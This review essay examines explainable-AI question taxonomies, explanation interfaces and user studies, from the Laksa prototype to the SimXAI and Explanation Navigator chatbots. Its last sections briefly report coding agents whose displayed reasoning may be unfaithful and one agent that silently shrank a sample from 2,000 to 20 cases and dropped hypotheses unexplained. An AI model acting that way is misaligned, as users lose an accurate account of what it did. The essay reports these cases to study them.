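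*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) expands the XAI Question Bank and a second, shorter list into 112 questions, which cover everything from preparing the data to checking the finished model. Only three of the 21 questions in the paper's overview concern the model's output. The others cover topics such as how the model learns, where it makes mistakes and whether it is fair.

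A list this long needs a filter, and Paterakis and colleagues assign each question to domain experts, data analysts or data scientists. This could spare a doctor using a medical model, who would be a domain expert, from reading about the model's training settings, but it can also hide information that matters to her. They assign "Are the data good enough?" only to analysts and data scientists, although the hospital's clinicians worried that the training data might not match their own patients. Designers would do better to use these labels to decide what to show first, and let anyone open the rest.

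*Explainable by Design* (Casey and Sousa, 2025) condenses its advice into five learning cards, 14 guidelines with questions for reflection, and a decision tree for choosing interface patterns.

*Development of a persuasive User Experience Research (UXR) Point of View* (Naiseh, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) presents a playbook for user researchers that starts from kinds of explanation instead of users' questions. Its first set of cards covers explanations of the whole model, explanations of one prediction, counterfactuals and examples. The counterfactuals card lists them as answers to "What if" questions, but in its example a loan applicant learns that $10,000 more income would have led to approval. In the Question Bank's terms, this answers a "How to be that" question, because the system, not the applicant, found the change. A designer who relied on the card might leave out a form where applicants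 could enter their own figures.

People may ignore or misread an explanation even if it answers the right question. The rest of the playbook addresses this problem, which the question lists hardly cover. Some cards deal with users who find that explanations are too complex or interrupt their work, and others with users who skim explanations or look only for confirmation of what they already believe.

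Naiseh and colleagues tried the cards on GPT-4, Gemini and Llama before involving designers. They prompted the models to apply the cards to tasks such as explaining a loan decision. Given a card about users who rush, one model produced a short summary with further details that users could expand, while another wrote a single dense paragraph. This is a quick way to find unclear instructions, but it can't show whether the cards help a designer choose the right explanation, because in the loan example the researchers had already decided what the model should explain.

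## Question menus and chat interfaces in use

An explanation interface can give each question type it supports its own control, such as a button or menu entry, though users may pick the wrong question. It can also let users type questions in a chat, where the software may misinterpret what they are asking.

### Laksa's question menu

Laksa, the prototype that shows a user's contacts whether she is available, had seven tabs showing its inferences about her, such as her availability, place and motion. She chose a tab, then a question from a drop-down list, and the answer appeared in a panel.

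Lim and Dey watched 12 people use Laksa, only one of whom had training in a computer-related field. Each spent about two and a half hours on a university campus acting out three to six scenarios, while Laksa ran on recorded sensor data to control the conditions. In one scenario, the participant was squatting in the library to get a book from the lowest shelf when a coworker called and the phone rang loudly. She then had to find out why Laksa hadn't shown her as unavailable, which was because it had placed her in a nearby office.

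The questions people opened depended on the situation. When nothing had gone wrong, they browsed, and a few used What If to check a case that worried them, such as whether their family could still reach them in an emergency. When they were checking on a friend, they mostly read the current inputs and made up a story that fit them. One participant saw that his friend's phone was lying flat and presumed the friend was "probably sleeping or taking a nap or eating".

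People asked the most questions when Laksa seemed wrong, and several chose Why first. One explained, "because I want to know why…why I'm available". Lim and Dey suspect that the word itself prompted the choice. If so, a Why button will attract people who would be helped more by another answer. In the library scenario, two participants found the fault quickly by reading the list of inputs, which gave their location as the office.

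People who expected a particular output could ask Why Not or How To. In Laksa, How To listed the general conditions for an output. One participant thought she should have been "semi-available" in the library, a status between available and unavailable. She asked How To and had to check three sets of conditions herself, whereas Why Not would have picked out the relevant one. When she found the condition "Place = Library", she thought it meant that Laksa had located her correctly. She mistook a general rule for a report on her own case and so missed the fault she was looking for. Another participant made the same mistake with a rule about talking.

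One participant complained about Why Not's "excessive use of negatives". Negated conditions may also have hindered the Why Not group in the 2009 experiment. But after several scenarios, one participant learned that Why Not gave much the same information about motion as comparing Inputs with How To, with less effort.

### Trying a situation or acting it out

What If helped one participant work out whether a fault lay in Laksa's rules or its sensing. She set the place to the library and the ringer to silent, and Laksa returned "semi-available", as she had expected. The rules were therefore working, so the sensing was probably at fault. Some participants filled in the form carelessly. One changed three values without noticing that her schedule was still set to work, and the result surprised her. Another forgot to change the place from the office to the library.

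In *Evaluating Intelligibility Usage and Usefulness in a Context-Aware Application*, Lim and Dey (2013) noted that some people used What If to try out a new situation, while others acted it out and read the Why answer.

Acting out a situation tests the sensors as well as the rules, while the What If form tests only the rules. If the phone wrongly detects that a user in the library is in an office, a What If query with the place set to the library still gives the right status, but she would discover the error by standing in the library. The phone also fills in every value, so she can't forget to enter her schedule. However, people are unlikely to want to stage some situations, such as a family emergency, to find out whether a call would get through. An interface that keeps the Why answer for the last few outputs would help people who act things out, since they may not be able to read the screen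 while cycling or sitting in a meeting.

### Too many questions and too many reasons

Laksa's explanations of availability could contain up to nine reasons, but most participants paid attention to only one to three features of their motion or the sound around them. One participant said there were too many questions to choose from, and another worked through the drop-down list in order. Certainty was popular because it was a single number. One participant believed that a friend was listening to music because Laksa reported 93% certainty, and was then confused to learn that the friend was in a meeting.

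Lim and Dey proposed showing only one to three question types at a time. Users would first see the output and its certainty. They could then ask Why, look at the inputs, or see how likely the other outputs were. The interface would offer Why Not and How To only after that, and What If would open when someone edited an input. This sequence follows the order in which people had asked questions, but Lim and Dey had not yet tested the design.

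A good display can also remove the need to choose a question. Laksa explained a user's location with a map that had one circle for her estimated position and others for places she had named. An overlap between her circle and the office circle showed why Laksa placed her at the office (Why), and a gap between her circle and the library circle showed why it did not place her at the library (Why Not). Participants called it "the bubble thing" and used it without naming a question. Lim and Dey found no equally simple picture for motion or sound, which depend on many unrelated features.

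People who understood an explanation still reacted to it differently. After learning that the library error came from imprecise location sensing, three participants forgave Laksa because they saw how hard the task was. Two others judged it more harshly because they wrongly assumed that phones can locate people as precisely indoors as outdoors.

### From a sentence to an operation

People using a chat interface don't need to know that the designer had a list of question types, but the software has to classify a question like "Would she still be at risk if her blood sugar were lower?" as a What If question.

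*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind most earlier systems, in which one module identifies the request, a second tracks the conversation, and a third puts the result into a prepared sentence. This design goes back to GUS, a dialogue program from 1977.

The 2023 system TalkToModel translates each sentence into a small formal language. A question about which feature mattered most for patient 12 would become an instruction to select that patient, run a feature-attribution method and return the top feature. For the translation, the system uses a language model trained on artificial pairs of sentences and instructions for the specific data set. The formal language also has operators that refer to the previous selection and operation, which allow the system to handle follow-up questions.

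InterroLang, from the same year, answers questions about models that process text. It classifies the user's sentence by intent, such as a request for a counterfactual, then fills in details such as which text to explain. It can also prompt the user for clarification. Adding a new kind of question takes work because developers have to supply labelled examples of each intent.

These systems put computed results into fixed sentences, so they are unlikely to make anything up, but they are much less reliable at working out what the user asked. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a user asked TalkToModel for the prediction if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left the glucose at 50, set the body mass index to 105 and predicted diabetes. With the glucose at 105, the model would have predicted no diabetes. When asked how to get a different prediction,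 InterroLang replied that this was probably outside its expertise. A third system, XAgent, could not identify with confidence what a user meant by "Why?"

### Letting a language model choose

Nguyen and colleagues' system, SimXAI, replaces the three modules with one language model that can call functions. They based its 11 functions on the XAI Question Bank, including one each for Why, Why Not, What If, How to Be That and How to Still Be This. The bank's categories have thus become a menu for the software instead of the user. For each question, the language model goes through these steps:

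1. It decides whether it needs a function to answer.
2. It chooses one by comparing the question with a short description of each function.
3. It takes the details, such as which patient the user means, from the question or the earlier conversation, and asks the user for anything missing.
4. It runs the function, which computes the answer with an ordinary explanation method.
5. It puts the result into words.

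SimXAI thus avoids asking a language model to guess how another model behaves. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often it chose the right function:

| Test | Questions | Right function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single questions | 462 | 86% |
| Short conversations | 26 | 88% |
| Long conversations about a sentiment model | 40 | 92.5% |
| Long conversations about a heart-rate model | 31 | 96% |

They suggest that accuracy was higher in conversations because context made the user's meaning clearer. But the test sets also differed in other ways. GPT-5.1 wrote the long conversations, some of them with the 11 function descriptions in its prompt, so those questions may fit the functions unusually well. The sets are also so small that one more mistake about the heart-rate model would have lowered the score by three points.

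The accuracy figures are based only on the choice of function, not the details passed to it. TalkToModel's answer about the body mass index would count as correct by this measure, because the system did run a What If query.

The language model can also distort a correct result when putting it into words. SimXAI's answers were faithful to the function's output in 93.6% of cases for the sentiment model and 91.5% for the heart-rate model. If these errors are independent of routing errors, about one in five answers to single questions would contain at least one of the two. SimXAI used a small language model based on Llama 3.1, from 2024. Current models are much stronger and would probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

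### SimXAI against TalkToModel

Thirty people without specialist knowledge used both TalkToModel and a version with SimXAI as its conversational part, in random order. The data, the diabetes model and the explanation methods were the same in both. Participants answered multiple-choice questions by asking the chatbot:

| | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
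| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Chat time | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

Twenty-four of the 30 preferred SimXAI, and five preferred TalkToModel.

The large improvement is in finding information. People answered questions such as how many features the data had, which feature mattered most for a patient, or what the model would predict if one value changed. They could look up each answer with the chatbot, so the scores don't show that they understood the diabetes model better afterwards, although the paper's title suggests they did. None of the questions was a Why Not or How to Be That question. Some questions also required follow-ups, which TalkToModel handles poorly. TalkToModel translates questions with smaller language models than SimXAI's, so a better language model may explain part of the difference.

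Participants gave SimXAI's response time a slightly lower rating than TalkToModel's, but the difference was not significant. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that waits of more than about a second interrupt people's thinking, and notes that some explanation methods need vastly more computation than others. An interface with a fixed menu of questions can compute likely answers in advance, which is harder when people can ask anything.

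### The selection problem

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, make a general argument for letting software match questions to explanations:

1. Each explanation technique answers only certain questions, so only some techniques can resolve a given uncertainty.
2. People express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but conventional interfaces need someone to choose a technique. Either the user translates her question into a technique, or the developer has already chosen one for her.
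3. Designers can't assume that users know how to match questions to techniques.
4. Users' choices are therefore unreliable, and a user may end up with a technique that can't resolve her uncertainty.

In their notation, *E* is the set of available techniques, ω is the user's state of uncertainty, and *E\**(ω) is the subset of *E* that would resolve it. The selection problem occurs when the chosen technique is not in *E\**(ω).

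Vlases and Morrison present this as an argument that still needs testing. They ask researchers to find out whether people's choices are unreliable and how far the problem affects end users and designers.

The Laksa study offers some support for the third premise. Its menu listed plain questions rather than technical names, yet some participants chose How To when Why Not would have served them better. This also suggests that replacing technique names with questions would not fully solve the problem. But one participant discovered the advantage of Why Not, which shows that people can improve with practice. Lim and Dey also observed only 12 people.

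People can ask the same question for different purposes. Suppose two people ask a lender, "Why did you decline my application?" One wants to get the loan next time and needs a counterfactual that shows a few changes she can make. The other wants to learn how lending decisions work, so a general account of the model would suit him better.

This is a problem for Vlases and Morrison's proposal. In their medical imaging example, a language model identifies the type of question the user has asked and passes it to one of four specialized explanation agents. They describe this router as a function from the user's sentence to the techniques that would resolve the user's uncertainty. But both loan applicants typed the same sentence, so the function would choose the same techniques for both. The router needs additional information, such as what each applicant plans to do with the answer.

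Vlases and Morrison acknowledge that a question may not fully express a user's uncertainty, and suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before choosing. Asking every time would be tiresome, so a designer might have the system ask only when the goal would change the choice. They report no test of the router with users. Routing tests like SimXAI's would not show whether it meets users' needs either, because a router could choose the function that fits the wording of every question and still give the first applicant a general account of lending.

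### Reading answers into an explanation

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found that people often don't notice when they have the wrong explanation, and find an answer in it anyway. This makes the selection problem more serious, because people who don't notice the mistake don't know to look for another explanation.

They interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. The applicant, Alex, had scored 31 and needed 50. Participants saw three explanations of his score, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and ICE curves showing how his score would change as each feature varied. They had to answer four questions from each explanation alone. No explanation could answer all four, and the numbers below show how many of the nine gave an answer that the explanation didn't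 support:

| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which features had the biggest impact on his score? | Supported | 7 | 9 |
| Did his current value help or hurt him? | Supported | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise his score? | 4 | 1 | Supported |
| What could he change to reach 50? | 3 | Supported | Supported |

Participants usually read the supported information correctly but had trouble when they wanted information the interface didn't support. One participant saw three negative attributions and concluded that the values were too low and Alex should raise them, but an attribution doesn't show whether a value should go up or down. For example, having already used a high percentage of his credit could count against Alex, and using more might make things worse.

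Everyone took the steepness or shape of an ICE curve as a sign of how important the feature was to the current score. But in the earlier loan example, someone with exactly the average income would get an attribution of zero for income, even if her income curve was steep. All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

Some of these mistakes are more understandable than others. In everyday speech, the most important feature may well be the one that would change the score the most, and a curve can show that. Xuan and colleagues were asking about the impact on Alex's current score, and people without technical training could easily miss the difference.

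The researchers also accepted it as correct when participants added up the effects of several ICE curves to work out how Alex could reach 50. This reading is doubtful because the total can be wrong if the effect of one feature depends on another, as it often does in a neural network.

Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", after a term from software engineering. An explanation hides how a method produced it, which is harmless as long as people only want the information it was designed to give. Once they want more, they need the hidden details to know the explanation's scope, meaning which conclusions it can support. Without those details, they make their own assumptions. The Laksa participant had made a similar assumption 15 years earlier when she read "Place = Library" as her current location.

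### Why further explanations did not correct the mistakes

The interviewers next put all three explanations on one screen, so participants had the information for every question. Most participants picked a favorite explanation and kept using it. One had judged feature importance from the ICE curves and then looked at the attributions. The two seemed to agree, and the participant took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another couldn't make sense of the attributions and went on using the curves for everything.

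Participants then used a chatbot that interpreted their questions and showed a suitable explanation, much as Vlases and Morrison recommend. Even so, misreadings often persisted. One participant assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones, and still thought so after reading about the attributions. Another learned that attributions show which features matter most, but said, "I would rather use ICE to find the information". The chatbot supplied the right explanation but did not mention that the participant had misread the earlier one.

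A misreading can do harm even if the user has since received the right answer. The next time she sees only ICE curves, she may again think they show which features counted most. She may also distrust a correct explanation because it seems to contradict her earlier misreading. One participant found it "very confusing" that the ranking of features for the whole model differed from the one for a single applicant, although both could be right.

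This evidence is thin because it comes from nine people who each discussed only one explanation with the chatbot. It suggests choosing the right technique is not always enough, but it can't show how often a chatbot that only chooses explanations would fail.

### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that also corrects misreadings. For each explanation method, they wrote down what it is for, how it works and which conclusions it does not support. When a user asks a question, the Explanation Navigator identifies the information she wants and checks whether the explanation on her screen can provide it. If not, it tells her why and shows an explanation that can, keeping the first in view.

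Suppose a user looking at ICE curves asks which feature mattered most. The Navigator replies that each curve shows how the score responds when one feature changes and the others stay the same, not how much that feature contributed to the current score. It then shows a feature attribution. It mentions only the limitation relevant to the question, because a full list would leave the user to work out which ones apply.

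The design draws on research into how people give up misconceptions. Presenting only the correct information often fails. Texts tend to work better when they name the mistaken belief, explain why it is wrong and offer an alternative.

An online study with 316 people compared three conditions. In each, the explanations were either feature attributions or ICE curves. One group saw the explanation with a short note on what it shows. A second had a chatbot that stated the scope of the explanation when a question went beyond it. A third had the full Navigator, which also supplied another explanation. Everyone studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

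| Correct answers | Explanation only | Scope stated | Full Navigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Feature attribution, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

On the unanswerable questions, stating the scope raised accuracy by 21.0 percentage points for attributions and 17.9 for ICE curves. Supplying another explanation as well added a further 16.0 and 26.3 points. All these differences were statistically significant. The questions generally had three or four options, so people guessing at random would have chosen "cannot tell" at least a quarter of the time. People with only the ICE curves chose it less often than that, which means the curves led them toward unsupported answers.

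People's scores on the answerable questions rose with the chatbots. For ICE curves, these scores were 13.4 points higher with the full Navigator than with the explanation alone. If the chatbots had taught people to answer "cannot tell" whenever they were unsure, scores on these questions would have fallen.

The paper's figures for overall accuracy with attributions are 49.3%, 61.5% and 76.0%. Weighting the table's results by four answerable and six unanswerable questions would give 44.3%, 61.5% and 71.6%. The three conditions rank the same either way, but the separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions are safer to use.

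### What made the difference

In the online study, no group used a chatbot that gave a second explanation without stating the scope of the first. The researchers left out this condition because the interviews had already suggested that it didn't work reliably. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the second explanation from that of the combination, and a second explanation alone might have produced much of the improvement.

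Some of the gain may also come from extra time. People with only the explanation finished the study in about 10 minutes, while those with a chatbot took about 16 and had to ask at least ten questions. Comparing the two chatbots is fairer because their users spent similar amounts of time and asked similar numbers of questions, and the full Navigator still did much better.

The test may also have favored the Navigator. Its descriptions of each method corrected misreadings from the interviews, and most of the test questions covered the same topics. Participants could remember these corrections a few minutes later and apply them to new applicants, but the results don't show that they became more careful with misreadings the Navigator hadn't mentioned. Even with its help, they got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

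A language model classified 77.5% of the questions people typed to the two chatbots as going beyond the explanation they were shown. Requiring people to ask ten questions probably raised this share, because they would soon run out of questions about one simple chart. Even so, a chatbot that can only discuss the current explanation will probably leave many questions unanswered.

Participants who saw feature attributions rated them as less detailed when the chatbot only stated their scope than when there was no chatbot. They rated the attributions as significantly more detailed with the full Navigator than with the scope-only chatbot, and also found the full Navigator more useful for understanding the explanation. They had reason to prefer it, since the scope-only chatbot told them that the chart couldn't answer their question but didn't answer it either.

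## User needs the question types leave out

An interface that answers every type of question could still leave users without what they need. Suppose a phone uses a model to select which messages ring. If its owner asks who decided that family messages can wait, none of the types covers her question. If she asks why her sister's message didn't ring, Why Not covers it, but a list of feature weights may not answer it. If she doesn't know that the phone held anything back, she won't ask. Adding question types helps only in the first case. The second needs better methods or displays, and the third needs an interface that offers information before anyone asks.

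### The 46 uncovered questions

Of the 170 user questions that Liao and colleagues found in their interviews at IBM, 124 fitted the XAI Question Bank's categories and 46 did not. They set aside 22 of the 46 because they didn't apply to AI products in general, such as "what is the summary of the article?" The other 24 gave them five new forms of question:

- How or why will the system change over time?
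- How can users change it?
- Why does it use this feature or this kind of data?
- What does this term mean?
- What has the system been like for other people?

People usually ask the question about features or data after getting an earlier answer. For example, a loan applicant who learns that her years as a customer counted against her may ask why the lender looks at them at all. The question bank lists all five forms under Others, and the researchers' table of explanation methods has no entry for any of them.

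The bank's categories covered 73% of the questions, or 84% without the 22. Both figures probably overstate its coverage, because a question counted as covered if it fitted a category, even if the bank contained nothing like it. Some of the questions also came up after the practitioners had seen the cards.

Lim and Dey had already named history, the provenance of inputs, and infrastructure failures as other gaps in their 2010 toolkit. The phone's owner might ask how many of her sister's messages the phone held back this week, whose calendar said she was in a meeting, or whether the network was down. The model doesn't contain this information, so the answers would have to come from a log, a record of where each input came from, and a check on the equipment. Infrastructure failures are especially difficult because a Why answer can be true and still miss the problem, as when the museum's system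 correctly reported no motion but its camera was unplugged.

### Art historians searching for images

The questions in the IBM interviews came from designers. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues tried the bank on users in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*. Twelve art historians each spent about 25 minutes searching museum collections with imgs.ai, a program that finds visually similar images, and said aloud what they were thinking. The researchers didn't prompt them for questions. Three researchers then matched the remarks to the bank's 49 questions and wrote new questions for needs that fitted none of them:

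| Topic | New questions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | 2 | What happens when I click this button? |
| Adjustable settings | 2 | What would the system predict if I changed this setting? |
| Output data | 4 | Which museum is this painting from? |
| Changes to the system | 2 | Does it learn from what I do? |
| Responsibility | 1 | Who made this system? |

"Which museum is this painting from?" looks like the kind of product-specific question that Liao and colleagues set aside. Sipos and colleagues turned it into a general question about the source of any item a system shows, which also applies to search engines and news feeds. Some of the 22 questions that Liao and colleagues set aside might also have generalized this way.

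The researchers also had trouble telling some of the bank's questions apart, and often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" Both questions belong to the How category, so the overlap wouldn't distort a count of categories, but designers who count individual questions can expect it. The researchers also found terms like "top rules" unclear and recommend that teams agree on definitions before using the bank.

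It is debatable whether a question about a button belongs in the question bank. According to Sipos and colleagues, Liao and colleagues left out usability needs because existing guidelines didn't say how to act on them. Sipos and colleagues object that a need should count even if no one can satisfy it. They are right, although a clear label would answer a question about a button without any explanation method. Questions about settings are harder to place because they can concern both the interface and the model, as when an art historian wonders what a different measure of similarity would do.

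Researchers who study ordinary software also define explanation needs broadly. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* bases a taxonomy covering many types of software on a survey of 84 people. Groen, Deters and colleagues report that users' explanation needs go far beyond justifying what a system did.

Sipos and colleagues show that the bank has gaps, but not how large the gaps are. They don't report how often each new question came up, and all their participants were art historians using one tool.

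### Patients using an IVF calculator

*Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) studies a public website that estimates the chance of a live birth over six cycles of in vitro fertilization. The site uses a form of logistic regression trained on the records of 113,873 women. Between May 2020 and October 2024, 48 patients and 14 health professionals left feedback. All the professionals said they understood the results, compared with 78% of the patients.

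The researchers coded 31 comments from 22 patients, using eight codes from the Question Bank and four of their own. The patients mainly questioned the tool's design and its choice of features. Apart from display problems, the most common theme was why the tool didn't take a particular feature into account. One patient with severe endometriosis noticed that the tool had no question about it and assumed her chances must be lower than the tool's estimate. A woman in a lesbian relationship pointed out that the time she had spent trying to conceive was irrelevant, because she had gone straight to IVF.

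None of the usual explanation methods can answer the question about endometriosis. A What If form has no field for it, and a feature attribution gives numbers only to the features in the model. The answer depends on what the developers did, and Sivaprasad and colleagues distinguish four possibilities:

| Why the feature doesn't count | What the patient could learn |
| --- | --- |
| The developers considered it, but it had no impact on the model | The data contained it, but it didn't help predict births |
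| Medical knowledge ruled it out | Earlier studies found that it wasn't an important predictor |
| The training data contain too few such cases | It is known to matter, but the estimate may be wrong for her |
| The model's developers didn't consider it | Nobody knows how it would change the estimate |

Endometriosis belongs in the top row. It was in the data but was not a significant predictor, and the website didn't say so. Even if it had, that answer might not have satisfied this patient, since a condition can make little difference across all patients and still matter in the most severe cases.

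Eleven people with experience of IVF also completed a survey, and four of them gave interviews. Only one person mentioned the model's accuracy unprompted, but eight of the 11 chose questions about performance or data from a list. No survey participant explicitly questioned the model's reasoning, but six chose a question about it from the list. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that lay users find it hard to express doubts about a model in technical terms. Ticking a question also takes little effort, as in the earlier surveys, but their interpretation is plausible. A patient who asks about endometriosis may well want to know how accurate the tool is for people like her.

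### Purpose, organizations and other people

People may have questions about a system they never operate. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people who could be affected by one of two systems. One was an Austrian algorithm that predicted how easily job-seekers would find work. The employment agency piloted it but never put it into regular use. The other was a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people's sleep, movement and eating. Participants had to vote on whether to adopt the system, and could first question a researcher for 30 minutes. For the last 15 minutes, they had a shortened version of the Question Bank.

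| Category | Questions | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System specifications | 187 | 48% | What features does the system consider? |
| System usage | 89 | 23% | How will it affect relations between people? |
| System context | 69 | 18% | What is the intention of deploying it? |
| Data | 43 | 11% | Are the data safe? |

Usage and context, which the bank hardly covers, account for 41% of the questions. The share would probably have been higher without the bank, because participants asked many of the questions about specifications only after receiving it, and some of those questions repeated its wording. The researchers' own list, the XAI Novice Question Bank, has 27 questions, 16 of which they mark as new.

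Eighteen questions were about the system's intention, such as what benefit to society the employment agency expected from the algorithm. These are "what for?" questions in Dennett's sense, which the usual question types leave out. Participants who thought a system was risky were especially interested in its purpose. Similarly, a loan applicant may want to know why the lender uses a model at all, which a list of feature weights would not explain.

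Another 14 questions were about how the system would affect people's dealings with one another, and 13 of these concerned the employment algorithm. One employment consultant said that some job-seekers open up only after several conversations, and wanted to know whether such conversations would still be possible. The answer depends on how the agency organizes its consultants' work, so it would have to come from the agency rather than from an explanation of the score.

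People may also want to know what others think of a system, and both question banks include this question. One designer at IBM suggested that a chatbot could help users by showing them what other people do. But other users' habits are weak evidence about whether a system is right. If most of a lender's rejected applicants never complain, the decisions may be fair, or the applicants may not know they can complain.

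### Contesting a decision

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs different information from someone who wants to meet its conditions. Suppose the lender in the earlier example recorded two missed payments, but one was the bank's own error. With one missed payment, the applicant would have scored 2 instead of −1 and received the loan. A counterfactual search might return "wait another year" because it starts from the recorded inputs and has no way to detect the error.

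An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know which values the lender used, where they came from, who can correct them and whether anyone will reconsider her application. Lim and Dey's Inputs type covers the values. None of the taxonomies has a question type for appeals, although the 2009 hierarchy's Control type comes close.

There is little evidence on how often people ask such questions. In the study by Schmude and colleagues, 28 questions were about how the system would fit into existing organizations, and some of these were about contesting its results. One participant asked, "What are the options for correction?" Only four questions were about who would be responsible for the system. These low numbers are weak evidence of what people who have been turned down would ask, because the participants were voting on a proposal and had no decision of their own to dispute.

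### Introducing clinicians to a tool

The evidence on what clinicians need when they first receive a tool comes mostly from designers. In the IBM interviews, one practitioner called answers about data and outputs "static explanations" because users mostly need them at the start, not day to day. A practitioner working on medical imaging wanted to tell users about the system's known failures so users would trust it to the right degree. Another said users wanted to know how the AI extracted information from clinic notes so they could change how they wrote the notes.

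A third practitioner, whose product supported treatment decisions, thought recommending a treatment was the wrong place to start, because doctors already know how to choose one and instead need help with "everything that happens around that decision". The team designed its explanations to follow a doctor's search for evidence: find a published paper, check that its patients resemble the current one, and show the paper's findings about the treatment.

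The Question Bank covers a tool's data and limitations, so a team could use it to write part of an introduction to the tool for clinicians. It is less useful for explaining how clinicians should change their work, which depends on the hospital's procedures as well as the model. None of this evidence shows what to tell clinicians first, or whether an introduction improves their decisions.

### Whether the Question Bank is circular

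Liao and colleagues built the bank from existing explanation methods, so one could object that it is circular because it presents the questions those methods can answer as the questions users need answered. A question that no method can answer doesn't get into the bank. Designers who rely on the bank then find no demand for an answer, and researchers have less reason to develop a method that could provide one.

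The researchers deliberately restricted the bank to find out how existing methods related to needs in real products. They describe the bank as a study probe, material used to prompt discussion in an interview. They also published the number of user questions that didn't fit, and invited others to revise and expand the bank.

This is a good defense of the 2020 study, because a probe with known limits can reveal what lies outside them. The objection is also only partly true of the question bank. Its "How," "Why," "Why not" and "What if" categories go back to questions that people wrote down for Lim and Dey. The "How to be that" category came from the methods, but six of the nine clinicians in the later hospital project asked such questions, so a category can start from a method and still match a real need.

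The objection is more serious when later researchers treat the question bank as a complete list. Liao and colleagues created the bank for interviews with designers, but Vlases and Morrison write that it exists because users can't be expected to match their questions to techniques. Their router would sort users' questions with the bank or a similar list, which has no place for the patient's question about endometriosis. A router that must choose one of the types might send her a feature attribution, which she could mistake for an answer. A "none of these" option would avoid this, and recording the questions sent there would show designers which needs the list still misses.

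### Covered questions with poor answers

Why Not is the clearest example of a question type that taxonomies include but interfaces often answer poorly. For example, the keyword highlights in IBM's products couldn't explain why the output a user expected hadn't appeared.

Answers about certainty can fail because of how they express it. One practitioner observed that people trust a colleague to mention any doubts, but that nobody states a percentage. The practitioner called a confidence of 67% "a stupid and hard to use metric". A phrase such as "check this one yourself" might be more useful, if the designer has tested how often outputs with that label are wrong.

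The IVF website's graph showed results by "cycle". The page defined the word, but many users missed the definition or didn't understand it, so the problem was the word rather than the method or the form. A designer who checked the page against a list of question types would have found nothing missing.

### Needs people do not express as questions

Some user needs aren't questions. All four interviewees in the IVF study mentioned the emotional or financial burden of treatment. One person, who had been through seven embryo transfers, said it was upsetting to hear figures like an 83% success rate. Accurately explaining how the model reached 83% would not help this person, but presenting the number more carefully might.

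Other people feel that their understanding is incomplete but can't say why, like some of Schmude and colleagues' participants. A researcher sat with them, ready to answer any question, so a better chat interface would probably not have solved the problem.

A question can also be a request. In one of the household-robot questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected, a person asked whether the robot was not afraid that a plate would fall off the edge of the counter. The person may have wanted the robot's assessment or may have wanted it to move the plate. The researchers excluded 144 entries from their data set, most of them commands phrased as questions, such as "Could you clean the fridge?"

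*Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters and Droste, 2025) collects signs that a user may need an explanation. Software could watch for these signs to decide when to offer one. For example, a phone might detect that its owner keeps reopening the list of held-back messages. But the signs are ambiguous. She may only be looking for an address her sister sent, and an unwanted explanation would interrupt her. Watching for confusion also can't help with a mistake she hasn't noticed, because she won't seem confused about it.

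### Questions about generated text and code

Language models produce text and code instead of a label or a score, and there is little direct evidence of what people want to ask about generated text. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, calls for more research on how different audiences understand generative AI. The small study of ChatGPT users mentioned earlier suggests that where a statement comes from is an important question, though people rarely asked it unprompted.

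None of the bank's nine categories covers this question. The Input category is about the training data as a whole, but the user wants the source of one sentence. The question that Sipos and colleagues added about the source of an item is closer, but it only makes sense if a source exists. That holds for a painting in a search result, which belongs to some museum, but a language model may have combined many texts or invented the statement. An interface that always shows a source could therefore mislead users, so interfaces should be able to report that they found none.

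In the 2022 workshops on code, people asked most about what they could give the model as input. More recent work focuses on the reasons behind the code. According to *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026), assistants often explain what their code does, but not why it suits the project, which alternatives they considered or what trade-offs they made. A programmer can usually work out what a short function does by reading it, but not that the assistant rejected a safer design because it ran more slowly.

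Some coding agents also display the reasoning that the language model writes before it acts. The 36 software engineers studied in *Useful but Unwieldy* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026) found these messages helpful but hard to work with. A message might answer several types of question before the user asks any, but she has to find the relevant part. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that the message may also be unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning.

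### Questions about AI agents

The usual question types are about one input and one output, but an AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching the web, running programs and editing files. *From Features to Actions* (2026) therefore distinguishes explaining a single prediction from explaining a sequence of actions.

The best evidence on what people want to know about such a sequence comes from interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers in *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their agents worked for periods from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One saw an agent discard promising hypotheses without giving a reason. Another found by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000.

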